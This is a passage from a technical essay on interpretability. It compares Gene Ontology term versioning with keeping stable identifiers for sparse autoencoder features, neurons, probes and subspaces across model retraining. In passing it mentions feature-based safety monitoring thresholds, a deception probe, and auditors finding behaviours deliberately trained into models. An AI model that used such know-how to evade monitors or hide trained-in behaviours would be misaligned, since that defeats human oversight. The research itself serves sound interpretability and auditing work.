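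GO's identifiers have made it possible to trace these changes. Groß and colleagues showed that three of the 15 terms lost from the rodent result had been merged, and that most of the others had lost or gained many annotations. For "regulation of immune system process", only 22 of the 143 annotations in 2010 were already there in 2007. Tomczak and colleagues explained the missing flu response by finding when the term appeared and how many genes it had each year.

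This kind of tracing is much harder without permanent identifiers. *Genome assemblies and annotations are not static and need support* describes how a gene called "gene001" in one version of a genome's annotation can become "gene042" in the next, sometimes only because the software numbered the genes in a different order.

A Gene Ontology identifier preserves only the meaning of a term, and the genes annotated with it can change completely. In 2007 and 2008, automatic annotation repeatedly added "apoptosis" (a form of cell death) to the human gene ACTC1 and removed it. A curator-reviewed annotation then kept the term there until December 2017, when it disappeared.

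Gillis and Pavlidis (2013), in *Assessing identity, redundancy and confounds in Gene Ontology annotations over time*, measured this kind of change by checking whether a gene's annotations in one edition were still more similar to its own annotations in another edition than to any other gene's. From one month to the next, 3% of genes failed this test, and 20% failed it after two years. If a random 3% of genes had changed permanently each month, about half would have failed after two years, so many of the monthly changes must have reversed or affected the same genes repeatedly.

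Huntley, Sawford and colleagues (2014) explain in *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* that annotations can also disappear for reasons unrelated to a gene's function. In 2011, removing one link between a function and a process deleted about 2,500 annotations that software had inferred from it. In 2012, an updated table of zebrafish gene identifiers removed about 15,000 more. The disappearance of an annotation therefore doesn't mean that it was wrong.

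Some changes clearly improve the results. *Representing Kidney Development Using the Gene Ontology* reports that after curators had concentrated on the kidney, the same kidney data produced many more enriched terms, most of them not enriched before. Jacobson and colleagues are less sure that the general growth in significant terms adds useful information. One response is to use fewer annotations. Aleksander and colleagues report that a reviewed set of human gene annotations gives far fewer enriched terms than the full set but still finds the biologically relevant ones.

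### GO's advice and how well people follow it

The GO Consortium's *Best Practices* recommends that outside databases and prediction tools use the latest version, get it directly from GO and avoid obsolete terms. Aleksander and colleagues ask users to cite the release and warn them to expect the largest effects in areas that editors have recently revised.

Using the latest version keeps an analysis current, but a new result is comparable with an old one only if a researcher runs both gene lists on the same release. Tomczak and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the gene list in a reusable file, along with the exact versions of the vocabulary and annotations. Jacobson and colleagues' website, GOtrack, reruns a list on past versions to show which of the list's terms have been stable.

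Many researchers and tool developers have not followed this advice. Tomczak and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Wadi and colleagues that many enrichment tools used outdated annotations. DAVID, a tool with more than 32,000 citations by May 2018, had gone nearly seven years without updating its GO annotations, and Jacobson and colleagues saw no great protest from its users. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers rarely report their GO version, and some tools don't show which one they use.

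### The cost of upkeep

GO now shrinks each year, after a long period of growth. Between 2004 and 2015, it gained a net total of about 2,200 terms a year. From late 2022 to mid-2025, editors added about 280 terms a year and withdrew about 1,500. The decline continued in 2026, from 38,560 terms in March, according to Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026), to 38,263 in June.

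Over the same three months, the number of annotations rose from 8.9 million to 14.7 million, while the number of species covered fell from 5,557 to 171. New research alone could hardly produce changes that large, so they probably reflect a decision about what to include in the release. Anyone comparing results from March and June needs to know about that decision as well as the changes to terms.

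Much of the upkeep is reading papers. Aleksander and colleagues report that curators extracted new annotations from roughly 15,000 papers in three years. Their article has more than 130 authors, which is a rough guide to how many people contribute but not to how much time each spends. Individual terms can also need repeated work, and by 2014 editors had changed the record for "apoptotic process" 54 times. A project on the peroxisome, a small compartment of the cell, produced 1,551 annotations for 88 peroxisomal proteins and 296 others covered in the same papers. It also identified 49 terms that GO lacked.

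The species databases that supply many of GO's annotations have trouble paying for this work. Genes to Genomes' *From Arabidopsis to Zea mays, there's a knowledgebase for that* describes funding for such databases as "unstable and decreasing".

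## Which Gene Ontology practices work for model features?

GO's editors withdrew 4,173 terms in less than three years, with help from more than a hundred contributors. Retraining a single SAE of 16,384 features with a new seed can remove about as many features at once. Any practice that a feature vocabulary borrows from GO therefore has to handle most cases without a person reading them.

Nobody seems to have published a scheme that applies GO's rules to SAE features, though the closest work covers parts of the problem. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces free-text labels with descriptions in a small formal language, much as GO's definitions follow a fixed pattern. The descriptions are about as accurate as ordinary labels and more consistent between features that behave alike. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) works in the opposite direction,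 using SAE features to match terms from different ontologies. The rules below are therefore a proposal and haven't been tried on a real release.

### What feature catalogues record today

Neuronpedia identifies a feature by its model, its source (the dictionary) and its index, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of tool use by AI agents, does the same. These identifiers locate a feature only within the dictionary from one training run, just as a line number locates a Gene Ontology term only within one edition of the file.

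A Neuronpedia entry contains much more than a label. The page for feature 14616 of a layer-12 dictionary gives the label "references to database models and their structure or definitions in code", the model that wrote it (GPT-4o-mini), the location of the SAE's weights, the text collection used for the page, and the share of tokens on which the feature fires (0.179%). Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that users can vote on labels, add their own and test the feature on new text. The last two rows of this table show the main gaps compared with a GO record.

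| GO record | Nearest counterpart in a Neuronpedia entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Address in one dictionary |
| Definition | Automatic label and example passages |
| Synonyms | Other labels that users have added |
| Parents | None, only a list of features with similar directions |
| Status, reason for withdrawal, replacement | None |

Old entries usually stay in the catalogue when a new dictionary appears. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b* page lists Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries of July 2024 next to a set of Matryoshka SAEs that David Chanin released in April 2025, but it doesn't link features in one set to features in the other. The catalogue groups dictionaries into releases, and a release usually corresponds to one research paper, according to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder*. This grouping shows who published a dictionary but not which older one it replaces. Often a new dictionary replaces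 none, because different groups published the old and new ones for different purposes.

Google handles new releases of its own dictionaries in a similar way. On its *Gemma Scope* page, it directs users of Gemma 3 to Gemma Scope 2 and keeps the original available for Gemma 2. Google had already completed the new dictionary files when Neuronpedia announced in its *Gemma Scope 2* notebook that label generation should finish by 26 January 2026. Because the model had also changed, few of the old labels could have been transferred to the new dictionaries without testing.

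Even the record of which model a dictionary belongs to can be wrong when people maintain it by hand. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page offers SAEs for a 4-billion-parameter chat model, but one sentence on the page describes them as trained on a 270-million-parameter base model. That sentence was probably left over from another page.

Old entries can also disappear. According to a February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company has deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. Neuronpedia still lists a Goodfire SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, so a second catalogue can keep features available after a company closes its own interface. Neuronpedia offers complete downloads of some SAEs on its *API and Exports* page and takes requests for others. Anyone who cites a feature would be wise to save a copy.

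### Separate the identifier from the address

Each feature in a vocabulary could have a permanent identifier that doesn't depend on its label, as GO terms do. Its record could also list its address in every dictionary where it appears. Below is a possible record, with an invented identifier, for the "with" feature that Bussmann and Leask found in two of their GPT-2 dictionaries.

| Field | Content |
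|---|---|
| Identifier | FV:0000001 |
| Label | The word "with" |
| Definition | The weights of feature 0 in the 768-feature dictionary, with its activations on a fixed set of passages |
| Addresses | Feature 0 in the 768-feature dictionary, feature 1290 in the 1,536-feature dictionary |
| Evidence for the match | Decoder cosine 0.99, effect not yet compared |

A feature's definition has to be a measurement, because many different features share a label. For a TopK SAE, the definition should include the whole dictionary, since each feature's activation depends on the other features. Researchers can then improve the label without changing the identifier. If someone runs the feature on more text and finds that it also fires on "without", the label was too narrow, but the feature is the same.

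With such records, each result of a matching search leads to a particular action. "Effect" here means what happens when the feature is removed, as in Li's output test.

| Result of the search | Action | GO counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Match in direction and effect | Keep the identifier and add the new address | A change of wording that leaves the meaning alone |
| Match in direction only | Give the new feature its own identifier, retire the old one, and add a consider pointer | Withdrawal with one term to consider |
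| Several narrower features | Give each its own identifier and point to all of them with consider | Splitting an ambiguous term |
| No match | Retire the feature, keeping its weights, passages and label | Withdrawal without a replacement |

The first row makes replaced_by mostly unnecessary. It would still be useful when two laboratories register the same feature separately and somebody later notices. The Cell Ontology, a vocabulary of cell types, uses the same two pointers as GO. A program can send an old identifier to a public lookup service and receive the term's record. The record for the retired term "osteoprogenitor cell" has one replacement that is safe to apply automatically, while the record for "cell by function" has three candidates and a comment on how to choose. Neuronpedia already lets programs request entries, so it could return the same fields.

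A doubtful match should get a "consider" pointer because, as Li points out, rejecting a good match only leaves it unused, while accepting a bad one leaves in place an edit that does something other than intended.

Absorption can let a bad match through. Suppose the "begins with L" feature keeps its direction and strength but no longer fires on "London" and some other names. The layer error, which compares what two features add at their own layer, then equals the missing share of the old feature's activity. If activations are equal, this is also the missing share of its tokens, so a bound of 0.25 would accept a feature that no longer fires on a quarter of them. That bound may be good enough for an edit, but a detector needs a stricter one, and the record should list the exceptions.

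Under OBO Foundry's *Stability of Term Meaning*, people make a similar decision case by case, judging whether a new definition still covers the same things. For model features, maintainers can use a numerical limit on how much a feature may change, provided that they publish the limit and say which use it is meant for.

Splits are easier to handle for features than in GO, where curators had to review the annotations to the histone-binding terms by hand. A program can recheck the evidence for a feature. If the weekday feature fired on a certain passage, for example, the program can run the new dictionary on that passage and see whether the Monday or the Tuesday feature fires. The pointer still has to be `consider`, since the right successor differs from passage to passage, but a person has to read a passage only if none of the candidates fires.

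### Why "blue square" is not a merger

In GO, editors merged two terms only when both meant the same thing, so every old annotation stayed true under the surviving identifier. Composition, in which one new feature, "blue square", replaces the old features "blue" and "square", doesn't meet that condition because the new feature differs in meaning from both old ones. If software replaced "blue" with "blue square" in old records, a finding that the "blue" feature fired on a blue circle would become false.

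The relation is closer to the one between a GO term and its parents. "Hexose biosynthetic process" is a kind of both "hexose metabolic process" and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process", just as "blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square". A finding can safely be moved up from "blue square" to "blue", because every blue square is blue, but it can't safely be moved down, because not everything blue is a square. In Leask and colleagues' example of three colours and three shapes, each of the six old features needs "consider" pointers to three of the nine new ones, which makes 18 pointers in all. "Blue square" is on the lists for both "blue" and "square".

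A matching program could easily get this wrong. Suppose all nine combinations are equally common, and each colour and shape has a direction of length 1 at right angles to the rest. The cosine between "blue" and "blue square" is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, just above the usual threshold. Now compare removing the old "blue" feature with removing "blue square":

- On blue squares, the new removal also takes away "square", a squared error of 1.
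- On blue circles and blue triangles, it takes away nothing, so "blue" stays, again a squared error of 1 on each.

The layer error is $(1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1$, as bad as removing nothing. Removing all three new blue features also gives an error of 1, because it takes the shape out of every blue object along with the colour. The group of three works perfectly as a detector, since one of them fires whenever an object is blue and none fires otherwise, but it can't replace the old edit. To remove only the colour, an engineer has to go back to the old "blue" direction.

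A record should therefore include the purpose for which a successor is valid. GO's two pointers cannot record this, but a mapping table could hold it in an extra column, next to the degree of match and the evidence.

### Migrating 16,384 features

In the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, each dictionary had 16,384 features, and the average reappearance rate was about 0.75. At that rate, if the SAE were retrained with a new seed, about $0.75 \times 16{,}384 \approx 12{,}300$ old features would have a candidate successor and about 4,100 would not.

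We don't know how many of the GPT-2 candidates would also have the same effect. In Li's three vision settings, 59%, 79% and 89% of the pairs with both cosines above 0.7 passed the output test. The following plan assumes the same range for GPT-2.

| Group | Approximate number | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Old features whose candidate passes | 7,300 to 10,900 | Keep the identifier |
| Old features whose candidate fails | 1,400 to 5,000 | Retire with a consider pointer |
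| Old features without a candidate | 4,100 | Retire without a pointer |
| New features without an old counterpart | 4,100 | Create new identifiers |

The figure in the first row is probably too high, because Gerasimov and colleagues checked only decoder directions, while Li's pairs also had to match in their encoder rows. The last row assumes that matching from new to old gives the same rate, which is reasonable when only the seed differs. In a few cases, two of the 12,300 old features will match the same new feature, and only the closer one can keep its identifier.

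The testing takes a manageable amount of time. At the speed Li measured on one vision encoder, comparing 12,300 pairs at the layer would take about two minutes, and running the full output test on all of them would take just under four hours. Li also describes a shortcut that accepts the verdict when the cosine rule and the layer rule agree and runs the output test only when they differ. In each setting, this left 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs to test, but 13 to 27 of the accepted verdicts were wrong. A large language model would need more time per pair, but the work is easy to divide among machines.

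Of the 4,100 features without a candidate, about 1,600 belong to the tenth of the dictionary that reappears in almost no other run. Most of the rest come from the middle group, whose members reappear about 60% of the time, so many would return after the next retraining. A retired feature therefore needs a way to return to use. Restoring its identifier doesn't break GO's rule against reusing identifiers, as long as the returning feature matches the stored definition.

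The unstable tenth would also clutter the vocabulary. If every retraining adds roughly 1,600 features that hardly ever come back, ten retrainings add many thousands of identifiers with little use. A simple remedy is to give each new feature a provisional identifier and make it permanent only when the feature turns up in a second run. Under Gerasimov and colleagues' definitions, at least 95% of the stable features (about 8,100 of 8,500) should pass this check, compared with no more than about 80 of the 1,600 unstable ones. The check requires one additional training run.

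All these numbers are for the mildest kind of change. In the small GPT-2 tests with different training text, fewer than a third of the features had a close match. At that rate, fewer than 5,500 of the 16,384 features would have a candidate match, and a laboratory might do better to start a new vocabulary and map it to the old one where possible.

### Compare every version with the original

Matching each dictionary only with the one before it can let small differences add up over several retrainings. Suppose the threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.7, and a feature points along (1, 0) in version 1, (0.71, 0.71) in version 2 and (0, 1) in version 3. Each neighbouring pair passes with a cosine of 0.71, but the cosine between the first and last versions is 0.

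With a cosine of $c$ at every step, the lowest possible cosine after $n$ steps is

$$\cos(n \arccos c)$$

as long as the total angle stays below 180 degrees. If each step turns the feature in a random direction unrelated to the earlier turns, the expected cosine is $c^n$.

| Cosine at each step | Two steps: random turns | Two steps: worst case | Five steps: random turns | Five steps: worst case |
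|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.59 | −0.63 |
| 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

Features won't drift if every run produces a slightly noisy copy of one underlying direction, because version 5 will then be no further from version 1 than version 2 was. But comparing only consecutive versions can't establish this, and comparing version 5 directly with version 1 takes no more work than comparing it with version 4.

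Chains of version-to-version matches also lose features that are still present in the latest version. If a feature appears in 90% of runs, a direct comparison of version 1 with version 6 finds it 90% of the time. An unbroken chain requires the feature to appear in all five later versions, which happens only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use chains to follow features through the training of two Pythia models. They train a separate SAE at each of seven checkpoints and link features whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.5. Two such links in a row could in principle connect features with a correlation of −0.5. They focus on roughly 50 long-lived features in each model, and for these they also compare the activations directly with those at the final checkpoint. The correlation is already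 high after the first 1% of training, so the chains seem to have followed these features correctly.

Li's results suggest how many identifiers could be kept through repeated direct comparison. Each sampled feature had one match in each of four other SAEs. In the three settings, 8%, 33% and 58% of features had matches that passed the output test in all four SAEs, not far below the 12%, 41% and 70% that passed in a single pair. If the four results were independent, only 24% would have passed all four in the third setting, rather than 58%. A feature that keeps its identifier once is therefore likely to keep it again, at least when only the seed changes.

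Comparing each new version of a feature only with the original can miss large differences between later versions. If versions 2 and 3 each lie 46 degrees from version 1 on opposite sides, they are 92 degrees apart. The effect test has the same weakness, because two versions whose effects each differ from the original's by half its size can differ from each other by its full size. A finding should therefore record which version it was made with, so that anyone applying a version 2 finding to version 3 can compare those two directly.

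If the model itself has changed, its activation space may have rotated, and cosine similarity between the new and original decoder vectors may be a poor test of whether two features match. The comparison then has to rely on where the features fire in the stored passages.

### Where the analogy fails

GO's editors mark a term obsolete when they decide that it is flawed or that another term works better. But a feature can disappear from a retrained SAE's dictionary just because training started from different random weights. In that case, its absence is no evidence against it, and calling it "obsolete" would be misleading. "Not found in version 2" would be more accurate, together with the feature's reappearance rate if anyone has measured it.

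As long as the model stays the same, a laboratory can also run the old and new dictionaries side by side, and often it is best not to migrate from the old one. Biologists can rarely keep using an old GO release, because they would miss what others have discovered since.

According to OBO Foundry, editors must withdraw a term if it turns out to refer to nothing real. That test is clear enough for mitochondria but not for an unstable feature, because the region of activation space around the feature may recur in every run while its exact direction is due to chance. GO doesn't have quite this problem, since its terms don't depend on a choice of axes.

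Model features have no single editorial authority like the one that maintains GO. Anyone can publish a dictionary for GPT-2, and several groups have. For a shared vocabulary, someone would have to decide which dictionary supplies the original definitions. Those definitions consist of weights, which a laboratory with a private model may not want to share. Song and colleagues discuss a related case, SAEs trained on private data, where outsiders can see the features but not how they were produced. They argue that features are more believable in that case if they recur across runs.

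Measurement makes up for some of this. Anyone with the weights can compute how often two features fire together and whether removing either one has the same effect, whereas a biologist can't compute whether two GO terms mean the same thing. Measurements could also be used to choose parent terms. Stecher and colleagues calculate the share of one feature's tokens on which another also fires. If a weekday feature fires on 98 of the 100 tokens where a Monday feature does, and also on many others, "weekday" is a good candidate for a parent of "Monday". They built such a hierarchy without labels.

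### Which findings can move without a person?

Even when a feature keeps its identifier, the findings attached to it don't all move equally well.

| Finding | Can move automatically if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The old and new features fire alike on the stored passages | Write a new label |
| Edit | The new feature passes the output test | Keep using the old dictionary |
| Detector threshold | Never as a bare number | Recompute it on the reference texts and test known cases |
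| Circuit | Never as a whole | Trace it again |

Moving **labels** to a retrained dictionary carries the least risk, but it may soon save little work, because *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a label-writing model that works on other dictionaries for the same language model without further training. A new label can be worded differently even when the feature is the same, so a search for the old phrase might miss it. Keeping the old label as a synonym, as GO does with old names, solves this problem.

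**Edits** depend on a feature's decoder direction, which can change while its label stays correct. In the smaller of their two models, Stecher and colleagues reset the long-lived features at the end of training to the decoder directions they had after the first 1%. This raised the model's prediction loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90). An early edit therefore could not have been carried forward to the final checkpoint, although an early label could have been, because the features had fired on much the same tokens all along.

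Goodfire scaled the strength of its edits by the highest activation seen for each feature, and that maximum has to be measured again for a new dictionary. Goodfire also found that a feature often has several near-copies. Strengthening a behaviour then usually worked with one copy, while suppressing it frequently required turning down more than one. If a retrained dictionary has two copies where the old one had a single feature, an old instruction to switch off that feature may no longer be enough.

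**Thresholds** can fail even when the feature is a perfect match. Li copied each SAE, dividing every decoder direction by some factor and multiplying its encoder row and bias by the same factor. Each feature still adds the same amount to the layer, and all 640 tested pairs passed the output test. But the activations are multiplied by that factor, which ranged from about 0.14 to 7.4, so a detector with a threshold of 10 would need one between 1.4 and 74 in the copy. Many SAEs avoid this problem by fixing every decoder direction at length 1, but activations can differ between runs for other reasons.

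Storing a percentile of a reference set, as in Anthropic's monitoring, is better because anyone with the reference set can compute the same percentile for a new feature. The result still needs to be tested on transcripts whose correct answer is known, because two features can each flag 1% of the reference set but flag mostly different cases.

**Circuits** are the hardest to carry over, because every part has to reappear. Marks and colleagues' circuit for subject–verb agreement had 86 nodes. At an average rate of 0.75, about 64 of them would have a candidate match after a change of seed. Circuit nodes may well be more stable than average, but even if each one reappeared in 98% of runs, independently of the others, all 86 would be present only 18% of the time ($0.98^{86}$). Even then, the links between them would need to be measured again.

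Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* require each circuit file to name its model and each node to have a layer, a feature number and a label, but the fields that would identify the dictionary are optional. If the file uses Neuronpedia's own feature pages, a formula combines the layer and index into one number (feature 5 of layer 2 becomes 33), which doesn't identify the dictionary either. A valid file can thus contain 86 feature numbers without indicating which training run they came from. Once a second dictionary exists for the same model, those numbers could point to the wrong features without causing an error. Making the dictionary fields compulsory would easily prevent this, and would be equivalent to GO's request that authors cite the release they used.

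## Can findings be tied to something steadier than a learned feature?

Researchers could avoid much of the work of maintaining a feature vocabulary by stating their findings in units that don't come from an SAE. These could be the model's own neurons, concepts defined by labelled examples, or multidimensional subspaces of the activation space.

### Neurons keep their numbers

The relevant neurons are in the model's feedforward layers. In many recent models, neuron $j$ takes the residual stream vector $x$ and computes

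$$h_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

and the layer then adds $h_j w_j$ to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate and the second sets the strength and sign. A neuron can therefore push along its output direction $w_j$ or against it, and researchers call these two cases its poles.

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require training an SAE or choosing a seed for it. Fine-tuning adjusts a neuron's weights in place, so neuron 2760 of layer 28 has the same address in Llama 3.1 8B and in every model fine-tuned from it with the same architecture. A neuron's activation also stays the same if the axes of the residual stream rotate and the weights rotate to match, because the dot products that determine it, $g_j \cdot x$ and $u_j \cdot x$, don't change. A stored decoder direction would no longer match its feature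 after such a rotation.

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix concepts. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In Bricken and colleagues' small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), cites these results and argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion from them. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many that appear to mix jobs seem to have gradually expanded from one. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

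The 90% figure depends, as Cammarata acknowledges, on how many weak activations one counts and on what one treats as a single job. It also counts each neuron's two poles separately, so a neuron with a different job on each side counts as two clean poles. If poles were clean independently of each other, about 81% of neurons would be clean on both sides.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron fired in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test easy. When the description was used to predict strong activations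 token by token, the predictions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models need more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. Many SAEs use only 50 to 100 features, though they are less accurate. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a full account of one token would be very long. The reply doesn't test the 90% estimate.

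### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

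The 1% figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to a single topic. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 2760 of layer 28 adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has one clear meaning, but a detector for biblical text built on it would also flag text about password crackers. Its automatic description covers only when it fires and doesn't mention John. A permanent record for a neuron would therefore need one label for its inputs and another for its output.

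The result also depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap use to interpret outputs. The lens averages, over many token positions, how small changes at one layer affect later activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions corrupts the average, and propose a corrected version. The 1% figure could change somewhat with a better lens.

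### Circuits made of neurons

Circuits are the findings that suffer most from retraining an SAE, so they have the most to gain from fixed units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated Marks and colleagues' subject–verb agreement task on Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the most influential neurons, set all others to their average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained:

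$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the correct form minus its score for the wrong one. If $m$ is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.8 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and setting those 200 to their averages removed nearly all the model's preference for the correct form. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller at the same faithfulness.

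Two choices made this possible. The first was to use the neurons' activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller than using the feedforward layer's output vector. Earlier comparisons had used that vector, whose individual numbers have no special role. The second was to change how each unit's influence is estimated. With the older estimate, neurons still did somewhat worse than features. Neuron circuits also have the advantage of leaving no reconstruction error to account for.

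After a fine-tune, a researcher could test the same 200 neurons again without matching anything. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They find that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned in pretraining, and their comparison helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Most of these fine-tunes were narrow, so an update that changes the weights as much as Gemma v1's chat training did would be a harder test.

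Catalogues are starting to cover neurons too. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced entries for 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November. The neurons' addresses will stay valid for as long as anyone uses those models.

### Neurons in a newly trained model

Training a new model from random weights removes the advantage. Neurons within a layer, like features in a dictionary, have no fixed order, so their index numbers in a new run are arbitrary.

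Most neurons also have no close counterpart at a different index in another model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron, they found the highest activation correlation with any neuron in each other model, averaged these values, and subtracted the same average for random mixtures of neurons. A neuron with averages of 0.80 and 0.25 would have an excess correlation of 0.55. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

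Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.27%) passed, along with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. At those rates, a circuit of 200 average neurons would keep between two and nine. After McCann's rotation between Pythia-70M models, 15% to 51% of SAE features still fired similarly. The neuron test is stricter, but the gap is large enough to suggest that features carry over to new models better than neurons do.

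The universal neurons usually have a clear meaning and fire rarely. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed GPT-2 Small through training and found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. Each one may not have kept its meaning, though, since a neuron could acquire a new role and a new partner. The researchers also report that removing the universal neurons, about 5% of the total, changed the model's predictions far more than removing all the others. That comparison needs repeating, because it is hard to see how a model could lose 95% of its neurons with little effect.

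In *Complete or Sparse* (2026), neurons that respond more selectively tend to have better counterparts in other models. This holds for all twelve pairings of four vision models, but only weakly for three language models. A selective neuron might still not recur, possibly because neurons can split when a model grows, much as features do when a dictionary grows. In Cammarata's vision experiments, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.

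### Concepts defined by examples

A second approach keeps the definition outside the model. Someone collects texts that do and do not show a concept, labels them, and trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and training chooses $w$ and $b$. When the model changes, an engineer runs the same labelled texts through the new version and fits the probe again. The direction $w$ may be completely different, but the labels still define "deception".

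Refitting avoids the main reason that SAE features shift, which is that they depend on the starting weights. With the usual penalty on large weights, this kind of classifier has a single best solution, whatever weights it starts from. Rotating the axes doesn't change its predictions either, because the new $w$ rotates with them.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, extend the idea from one concept to a whole dictionary. Their test sentences look like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the recipient, the repeated name and the order of the names. A supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute and writes an activation as

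$$x \approx \bar{x} + v_{\text{recipient}} + v_{\text{repeated}} + v_{\text{order}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A simple way to find the vector for "recipient is Mary" is to average the activations over all such sentences and subtract $\bar{x}$. If $\bar{x}$ is (2, 2) and the Mary average is (5, 2), the vector is (3, 0). If Anna's vector is (0, 2), replacing Mary with Anna turns an activation of (6, 3) into (3, 5). For an updated model, the engineer computes new averages from the same sentences.

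Makelov and colleagues built these dictionaries as a standard for judging SAEs, not for tracking versions. The supervised dictionaries reproduced the activations well and gave better control over the model's answer than SAEs did. Labels prevent two faults found in the SAEs, which tended to learn only the stronger of two concepts, even when the difference in strength was small, and which split yes-or-no concepts into many features that were harder to interpret. A supervised dictionary, by contrast, always has exactly two vectors for the order of the names.

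Newer comparisons mostly support the same conclusion. CLaS-Bench, by Lamsiyah and colleagues, tests how well methods control the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. Two of the methods compared average activations between languages, one using raw activations and the other using SAE features. The raw version scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3, although their best settings used different layers, which may account for part of the gap. In classification, a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others found that much of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared when ordinary probes could also use every token in a passage. Shone and Dunlap's neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they steered models about as well as trained methods.

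A fixed set of examples can still pick out the wrong concept. In the data Marks and colleagues used, gender predicted profession perfectly. A probe trained on such data might rely on profession in one model and gender in the next, yet score perfectly on the stored examples both times. The set has to include cases that separate the two, such as female professors and male nurses. A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so a good score doesn't show that the concept affects the model's behavior.

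The greater drawback is that a probe can find only what someone thought to label. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation based on human-chosen attributes can overlook useful features outside that list. For instance, probably no one would have collected examples of a "toxic persona" before Wang and colleagues found that feature. SAEs could still be used to find features. A person could then label passages on which a feature fires, along with similar passages on which it doesn't, and use those to define the concept from then on.

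### Findings about whole subspaces

If unstable features differ between runs but span much the same subspace, a finding could refer to the subspace. Instead of "feature 412 represents Wednesday", a paper might report that a two-dimensional subspace at layer 12 encodes the day of the week, and that removing it ruins the model's answers about weekdays but not about months.

To state this precisely, let the columns of $Q$ be $k$ directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span the subspace. The part of an activation inside it is $Px$, with

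$$P = QQ^\top$$

and the edit that removes it is $x' = x - Px$. Turning the axes within the subspace replaces $Q$ with $QO$, where $O$ is a rotation, and $QO(QO)^\top = QOO^\top Q^\top = P$. Two SAEs with quite different features therefore give the same edit if their features span the same subspace.

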